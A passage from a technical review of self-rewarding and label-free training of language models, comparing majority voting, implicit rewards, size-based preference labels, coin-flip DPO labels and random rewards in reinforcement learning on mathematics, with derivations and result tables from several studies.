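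Training can then entrench the error. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a case in which a popular wrong answer earns the reward and takes a larger share of the vote each round. The paper checks answers with an external tool to prevent this. Other remedies use only the model's own signals. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards a majority only if it is strong enough, and Xing, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding the Journey, Not Just the Destination*, give more weight to solutions whose token-by-token confidence stays steady. Neither method can detect a mistake that the model makes confidently nearly every time.

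Haoyu Wang and colleagues tested several signals on five small models and six benchmarks. One of them, RENT, rewards low entropy (confident predictions), so it resembles the log-probability signal. Their own method, which uses DPO, adds up the implicit rewards of all solutions that reach the same result, treats the result with the highest total as correct, and makes smaller updates where agreement is weak. The table counts the 30 model-benchmark pairs by how final accuracy compares with the starting model's.

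| Signal | Higher | Lower | Training collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low entropy, reinforcement learning | 7 | 12 | 11 |
| Votes, reinforcement learning | 23 | 4 | 3 |
| Implicit rewards summed by result, DPO | 27 | 1 | 2 |

Some of the differences are small, but the gap between the first two rows is hard to attribute to chance. A model's confidence in its wording appears to be a much less reliable guide than agreement on the result. Both agreement-based methods collapsed on the 2025 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, with the two models that had started below 1%. The majority answer from those models would rarely have been correct.

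A wrong majority does not explain every failure, however. Training on votes lowered Qwen2.5 1.5B from 39.5% to 10.9% on a set of mathematics questions, while the DPO method raised it to 45.3%. The DPO method cannot correct a wrong majority either, so unstable training was probably part of the problem.

### Labels from model size

A label can also come from knowing which model wrote each answer. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly developed 8-billion-parameter model, on pairs of answers written by two smaller models. They always labeled the answer from Qwen2.5 3B as chosen and the one from Qwen2.5 1.5B as rejected, without having a model compare the two.

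| Preference data for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B, labelled by size | 63.4 |
| The same answers, labelled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Original Tülu 3 data, with stronger models' answers and GPT-4o's labels | 63.0 |

The second and third rows effectively compare two judges. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of pairs, and replacing the rule with GPT-4o's verdicts did not raise the average. The chosen answers came from a model about as good as the one being trained, so the trained model learned more from the difference between the answers than from good examples.

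A toy experiment by Geng and colleagues isolates that effect. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After DPO that preferred answers with three headings over answers with two, it wrote 81.1. With the preference reversed, it wrote 1.1, and when both answers had three headings, it wrote 6.1. With either preference, DPO moved the model past the heading counts in its training examples.

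Geng and colleagues also proved a version of this for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Training pushes a student towards one teacher's predictions and away from a weaker teacher's. Let $a_0$, $a_c$ and $a_r$ measure how closely the student, the better teacher and the weaker teacher align with the truth, where 1 is perfect. The student can improve if

$$(a_c - a_r)(1 - a_0^2) > a_0\,e,$$

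where $e$ measures how far the difference between the teachers points in the direction of the student's own errors. With many dimensions, $e$ is usually small. For example, if the student is 80% accurate and the teachers 70% and 60%, at least 90% of such teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

Training on correctly ordered pairs can still make a model worse. Tülu got worse after DPO training to prefer Qwen2.5 72B's answers to those of the 14B or 32B model. Geng and colleagues suspect that both answers in each pair were much better than Tülu's own and that DPO lowered the probability of both.

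The version closest to self-rewarding gained much less. Training Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of Llama 3.2 3B raised its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3, while training it on the reverse preference lowered the average to 63.2. The anchoring experiments lacked a similar control that always prefers the current model's answer to an older model's. The small gain here suggests that knowing which model wrote each answer doesn't account for all of anchoring's benefit, although this test ran for only one round and used a smaller model instead of an older one.

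### What is left for explicit judgment

A model's improvement under self-judging is weak evidence that its judgments are good, because signals that involve no judging can produce gains at least as large. But the original Llama 2 70B experiment did not meet the conditions that most of these signals need. Its first-round model had no earlier preference training from which to derive an implicit reward, most of its prompts had no single result to vote on, and one model wrote all the answers. Log-probability was available, but the evidence for it comes mainly from reasoning tasks and multiple-choice questions. Explicit judgment may therefore still supply information that these signals lack on open-ended instructions.

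A judge could also in principle reject a popular wrong answer by finding the faulty step. To do this, the model must notice a mistake when judging that it usually makes when answering. Prasad and colleagues used votes partly because earlier work had found models poor at assessing their own solutions to hard problems. For open-ended instructions, a direct test would label the same batch of answers once with the self-judge and once with log-probability, applying the same length correction to both.

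## Random labels and random rewards

Votes and implicit rewards can replace the judge, but unlike random labels, they still carry information about which answers are better. If a model improved when every preference pair was labelled at random, the gain would have to come from the training procedure itself. Judging by the DPO loss, this should not happen on average, but something similar has happened in reinforcement learning on mathematics.

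### What coin-flip labels do to the DPO loss

Take one pair of answers, and let $h$ be the implicit reward of the first minus that of the second. When a round starts, the model equals its reference and $h$ is 0. If a labeller chooses the first answer with probability $p$, the average loss is

$$L(h) = -p \log \sigma(h) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-h).$$

This has the same form as CREAM's loss, with $p$ in place of the consistency rate. Since $\sigma(-h) = 1 - \sigma(h)$, its slope is

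$$\frac{dL}{dh} = -p\,\big(1-\sigma(h)\big) + (1-p)\,\sigma(h) = \sigma(h) - p.$$

The loss falls as $h$ rises until $\sigma(h) = p$, and increases after that. Its minimum is therefore at

$$h^* = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If a fair coin decides which answer is labeled as preferred, $h^*$ is 0. The model then keeps the reference model's odds between the two answers, so on average it learns nothing. If $h$ drifts above 0, the slope $\sigma(h) - 0.5$ is positive and training pushes $h$ back down, and the reverse happens below 0. This is true of any pair, so even a judge that picks its highest- and lowest-scoring answers can't steer training on average if a coin decides their order.

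Suppose the first answer is better, so $p$ is the labeller's accuracy. The table uses the accuracies that Yuan and colleagues measured for their judge before it was trained on judging examples, after that training, and after two rounds of the loop. $\beta$ is 0.1, as in their experiment.

| Accuracy $p$ | First step, relative to perfect labels | Best margin $h^*$ | Change in log-odds, $h^*/\beta$ | Factor by which the odds of the better answer grow |
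|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.651 | 0.302 | 0.62 | 6.2 | about 510 |
| 0.787 | 0.574 | 1.31 | 13.1 | about 474,000 |
| 0.817 | 0.634 | 1.50 | 15.0 | about 3.1 million |

The factors in the last column look extreme because they apply to whole answers. A change of 15 over a 300-token answer is only 0.05 per token. A short training run may also stop long before it reaches the minimum.

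The size of the first step is easier to interpret. The slope at $h = 0$ is $0.5 - p$, or $-0.5$ when the labels are perfect, so the average first step is $2p-1$ times as large as with perfect labels. The judging examples nearly doubled this factor, and the two rounds of the loop added about another 10%.

More pairs can make up for lower accuracy, but only if the labels are more accurate than chance. If a labeller's errors are independent, the useful signal grows in proportion to the number of pairs, while the noise grows only with its square root. So a labeller with 65.1% accuracy needs about five times as many pairs as one with 78.7% to reach the same ratio of signal to label noise.

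### Limits of the calculation

Real judges do not make errors at random. A judge that always picks the longer answer might be right 65% of the time, but for any particular pair its $p$ is either 1 or 0. When it is wrong, the loss pushes towards the worse answer at full strength. These errors all favour length, so they add up instead of cancelling. A judge that is right half the time can also have consistent preferences, so Zhou and colleagues' self-judge on Mistral 7B, which was at chance accuracy, was not necessarily equivalent to random labelling.

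People also disagree about which answer is better. *ROPO* (2024) proves that if people prefer the first answer with probability $P$ and a fraction $\eta$ of the labels flip at random, the best model under the DPO loss gives that answer a preference probability of $P + (1-2P)\,\eta$. With $P = 0.9$ and 20% flips, this is 0.74. Random flips pull every preference towards 50%, and the clearest preferences move the most.

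A training set also contains only one coin flip per pair. With 3,964 pairs, as in the first round on Llama 2 70B, the share of heads typically differs from 50% by about 0.8 percentage points. If the longer answer wins 50.8% of the time, the push towards length is 1.6% as strong as it would be if the longer answer always won. This push is small, but the model can drift in many other directions at the same time.

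Memorisation is a bigger problem. When the label of a pair never changes, the loss on that pair keeps falling as $h$ moves in the label's direction, so over several passes the model can memorise each random label, with unpredictable effects on other prompts. The pull back to the reference also works only within a round, because the self-rewarding loop uses the already drifted model as the next round's reference.

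The model can change even when $h = 0$, because DPO can lower the probability of both answers in a pair. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) links this problem to the logarithm in the loss, which can make the rejected answer dominate the update.

### Experiments with flipped preference labels

Several experiments have flipped some of the labels in ordinary DPO. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) did this on a planning task, Plasma Plan, and compared the trained model's answers with those of PaLM 2-L.

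| Labels flipped | $2p-1$ | Win rate against PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | not applicable | 47.7% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 83.0% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 81.5% |
| 30% | 0.4 | 79.6% |

Raising the flip rate from 10% to 30% halves the expected first step, but it removed only about a tenth of the gain. The final result evidently depends much less on label accuracy than the first step does. A longer run can partly make up for smaller steps, and a slightly better answer raises the win rate as much as a much better one.

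Flipped labels do more damage when measured by preference accuracy. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), preference accuracy fell from 63.63% to 55.23% as the share of flipped labels rose from 0% to 40%. With the paper's robust variant of DPO, it fell from 66.22% to 58.83%. Both remained above chance, as expected when most labels are still correct.

If the flip rate $\epsilon$ is known, one can correct the loss. The method in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) replaces the usual loss $\ell(h)$ for a pair, where $h$ is now the margin in favour of the answer labelled chosen, with

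$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(h) - \epsilon\,\ell(-h)}{1-2\epsilon}.$$

Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss with clean labels. The denominator is the same factor $2p-1$ as before, with $p = 1-\epsilon$. At a flip rate of 40%, the correction divides by 0.2, which magnifies noise fivefold. At 50%, it divides by zero, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that no learning is possible.

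*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead estimates a separate weight for each pair during training. The win rate did not fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%. It was also higher than that of ordinary DPO with clean labels, perhaps because the original labels already contained errors or because learning less from doubtful pairs helps in general. The paper also proves that finding every flipped label from a single annotation per pair requires answers that differ clearly in quality, and that the required difference grows with the logarithm of the number of pairs. Two samples from the same model often differ much less clearly.

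These experiments test robustness to noise, since the labels were still right at least 60% of the time. There seems to be no published run of the self-rewarding loop that labels every pair by coin flip, although an appendix might contain one. Wang and colleagues swapped judges within the loop, but none of their judges was random. Stranges and Yang's run with random ratings is weak evidence about the loop, because even informative ratings hardly changed their model.

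The missing run would take little compute because it could reuse the pairs from an existing experiment. By the calculation above, win rates and answer lengths should stay close to their starting values on average. The run would need several random seeds, since a single run can drift in either direction. It would also need a fixed stopping point, because using an external judge to pick the best of several checkpoints could by itself make random drift look like a gain.

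### Random rewards for Qwen2.5-Math

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model answers mathematics problems and a program rewards each answer with 1 if its final result is correct and 0 otherwise. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced this reward with weaker or meaningless ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, for 300 steps and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model scored 49.4% before training.

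| Reward | Answers that earn a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Those with the correct result | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the untrained model's most common result | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Those that match the most common result, on problems where it is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Each answer with a probability of 50% | 21.4 |
| Format | Those that put a result in a box | 13.8 |

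The random reward produced 74% of the gain from correct rewards. It also worked when the chance of a reward was 70%, 30% or 0.1%. When every reward was 0, the model did not change, because there was nothing to learn from.

The gains did not extend to every test. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct ones 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, written after the model's training data ended, rewards other than the correct ones changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Llama 3 and OLMo 2, an openly developed model family, mostly gained little from random or incorrect rewards, and some got worse.

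### Clipping and habits from pretraining

The result is surprising because random rewards should cancel out. Shao and colleagues trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of 16 answers per problem. Each answer's advantage $A$ is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Under a random reward, the average advantage of any answer is zero.

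Shao and colleagues suggested that clipping, a safeguard against large updates, breaks this balance. Let $R$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. For each token, GRPO maximises

$$\min\big(R A,\ \text{clip}(R,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big),$$

where the clip function keeps $R$ between 0.8 and 1.2. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, positive advantages stop raising it, but negative ones can still lower it. Once it has fallen by more than 20%, only positive advantages still have an effect.

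Clipping treats likely and unlikely tokens differently. A token that starts at a probability of 85% has an upper limit of 102%, which it can never reach, so clipping never limits its increase. A token that starts at 2% reaches its limit at 2.4%. Training therefore tends to reinforce whatever the model already does often.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such habit is writing Python code while solving a problem, even though it can't run the code. Before training, 65.0% of its answers contained code. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. After training with random rewards, 95.6% of its answers contained code. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised the score to about 59.5%, accounting for roughly half of the gain.

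Prompting could achieve much of this without training. When Shao and colleagues made the model begin each answer with a sentence saying it would use Python, its score rose to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Strengthening a model's existing behavior helps only if that behavior makes it more accurate. A version of OLMo 2 already wrote code in 98% of its answers, but it was less accurate with code than without.

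Shao and colleagues originally presented clipping as a hypothesis and left the exact mechanism open, but in the February 2026 revision they present it as the explanation. Their runs without clipping showed no robust gain, though some random seeds still reached high scores.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and scores often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also calculated that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is weaker evidence than the runs, because the unclipped part averages to zero under random rewards, while a small bias from clipping can build up over many updates.

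### Memorised questions and low baselines

Qwen2.5-Math may also have seen the test questions during pretraining. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. On a newer test, LiveMathBench, it completed none of the problems.

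Wu and colleagues then trained the model on randomly generated arithmetic expressions, which it could not have memorised. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and inverted rewards, which favour wrong answers, caused a rapid collapse. They conclude that random rewards mainly help the model retrieve answers it has seen before. But arithmetic leaves less room than competition problems for choosing a better method, so the test may also have removed the benefit of habits such as writing code.

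Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorisation inside the trained model. On MATH-500, training with misleading rewards made the answers more predictable to the model but the full text, including the question, less predictable. They traced answer retrieval to layers 18 to 20 and could strengthen or weaken it by rescaling parts of the network. However, they treated every question that changed from wrong to right during training as memorised, though some may have improved for other reasons.

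On LiveMathBench, Yan and colleagues found a small gain on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They think the model may have learned to set out its solutions better, which would require neither memorisation nor informative rewards.

Part of the gain may come from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen models did much worse on MATH-500 when questions were put in the models' official chat format. Training can recover that loss just by teaching the model to handle the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including one by Shao and colleagues, and found that most reported lower starting scores than official or standardised evaluations did.

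*Spurious Rewards*, Graphcore Research's summary of the paper, estimates that correcting the baseline would reduce the gain from random rewards to about 5 points and from correct rewards to about 15. The adjustment is rough because a better evaluation might also raise the trained models' scores. If it is close, correct rewards helped about three times as much as random ones, which makes the original result much less puzzling.

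### Stronger models and later checkpoints

Random rewards have also helped models outside the Qwen family. Chen and colleagues used them to train a Llama 3.1 8B model that had learned from the reasoning of the stronger DeepSeek-R1. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, although training broke down around step 150. The model also improved with clipping. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains, so Chen and colleagues concluded that stronger models benefit more.

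To explain this, they calculate how much of the useful signal random rewards destroy. If $n$ of $G$ sampled answers are correct, the expected loss is

$$\frac{n\,(G-n)}{G}.$$

With 16 answers, the lost signal is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. This equals the total signal that correct rewards would have given, so on average none is left in either case. The loss is smaller for a strong model only because correct rewards would have given it less signal. The formula can help explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why they improve.

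*Mirage or Method?* (2025) also concludes that the effect depends on what a model can already do, specifically how often it finds a correct answer within several attempts before training. Random and other misleading rewards helped the paper's Llama model on only two types of logic puzzle.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested the role of the model more directly. They took two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly after training moved to more task-focused data. Each checkpoint answered synthetic arithmetic problems, and both then trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. They ran each combination 16 times.

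| Answers written by | Model trained | Accuracy before | Average gain, points | Accuracy after the best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same data, so the quality of the sampled answers cannot fully explain the gains. Memorised test questions can't fully explain them either, because the problems were synthetic. Mao and colleagues argue that random updates can bring out abilities that a model already has but rarely uses.

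Another experiment replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy never rose above 23%. The instruction seems to have been enough to elicit relevant behaviour, which some of the random updates then strengthened.

Judging random rewards by their best runs overstates their effect. Finding the run that reached 80.0% requires checking its answers, which brings back the information that the random reward removed. The average gain for that group was only 4.5 points. Even the averages may partly reflect low starting scores, since an accuracy of 13.5% has much more room to rise than to fall. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty rewards, considers the dispute open because the studies used different prompts, clipping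 settings and models.

### Why the result may not apply to DPO

DPO has no clipping, so the bias that Shao and colleagues describe cannot arise in the same form. The closest evidence comes from Oertell, Zhan and colleagues, who compared four algorithms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. The two algorithms with clipping were GRPO, which raised the score with one random seed and lowered it with another, and PPO, which also changed performance considerably. The two without clipping, RLOO and REBEL, stayed flat with random rewards but improved with correct ones.

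REBEL is the most relevant because, like DPO, it compares two answers to the same prompt. It fits the difference in their log-ratios to the difference in their rewards:

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} - \log\frac{p(y')}{q(y')}\right] - \big[r(y)-r(y')\big]\right)^2$$

Here $q$ is the model from the previous round, $r$ is the reward and $\eta$ now sets the size of the update. If the rewards are random, their average difference is zero, so the fit that is best on average leaves the odds between the answers unchanged. Coin-flip labels have the same effect in DPO. But Oertell and colleagues did not test DPO, and Chen and colleagues' gains without clipping show that performance can still drift upwards in other unclipped training.

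Shao and colleagues also trained without a penalty for moving away from a reference model, whereas DPO includes the reference in its loss, which limits random drift within each round. The starting models differ too. Shao and colleagues found that models that had already been through reinforcement learning gained very little from nearly any reward. Many self-rewarding experiments start from models already tuned to follow instructions, so random training may have fewer unused behaviors to bring out.

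Random-label DPO could still change a model by causing drift from one round to the next or by shifting probability to answers outside the training pairs. The mathematics results are a good reason to run the control, but not a reason to expect a gain.

### The risk of relying on one model family

The same reward can help one model family and harm another. When Shao and colleagues repeated the majority-vote method from *TTRL* on ten models, it consistently helped the Qwen models but often did nothing for the others. Testing only Qwen could therefore have made the method look more general than it is. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including misleading rewards as a control.

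This problem could directly affect self-rewarding experiments on mathematics that use Qwen2.5-Math, such as those in Zhang and colleagues' *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*. Prasad and colleagues' voting results are more convincing in this respect because the experiments used Llama 3 and more accurate labels led to larger gains.

Most of the experiments on open-ended instructions used Llama or Mistral, and their benchmarks have no single correct answers to memorise. But training can strengthen existing tendencies there too. A model that sometimes writes long, well-organised answers may score higher once it does so consistently, wherever the labels come from. The near parity between the self-judge and the external judges on Llama 3.1 8B may also depend on that model's tendencies.
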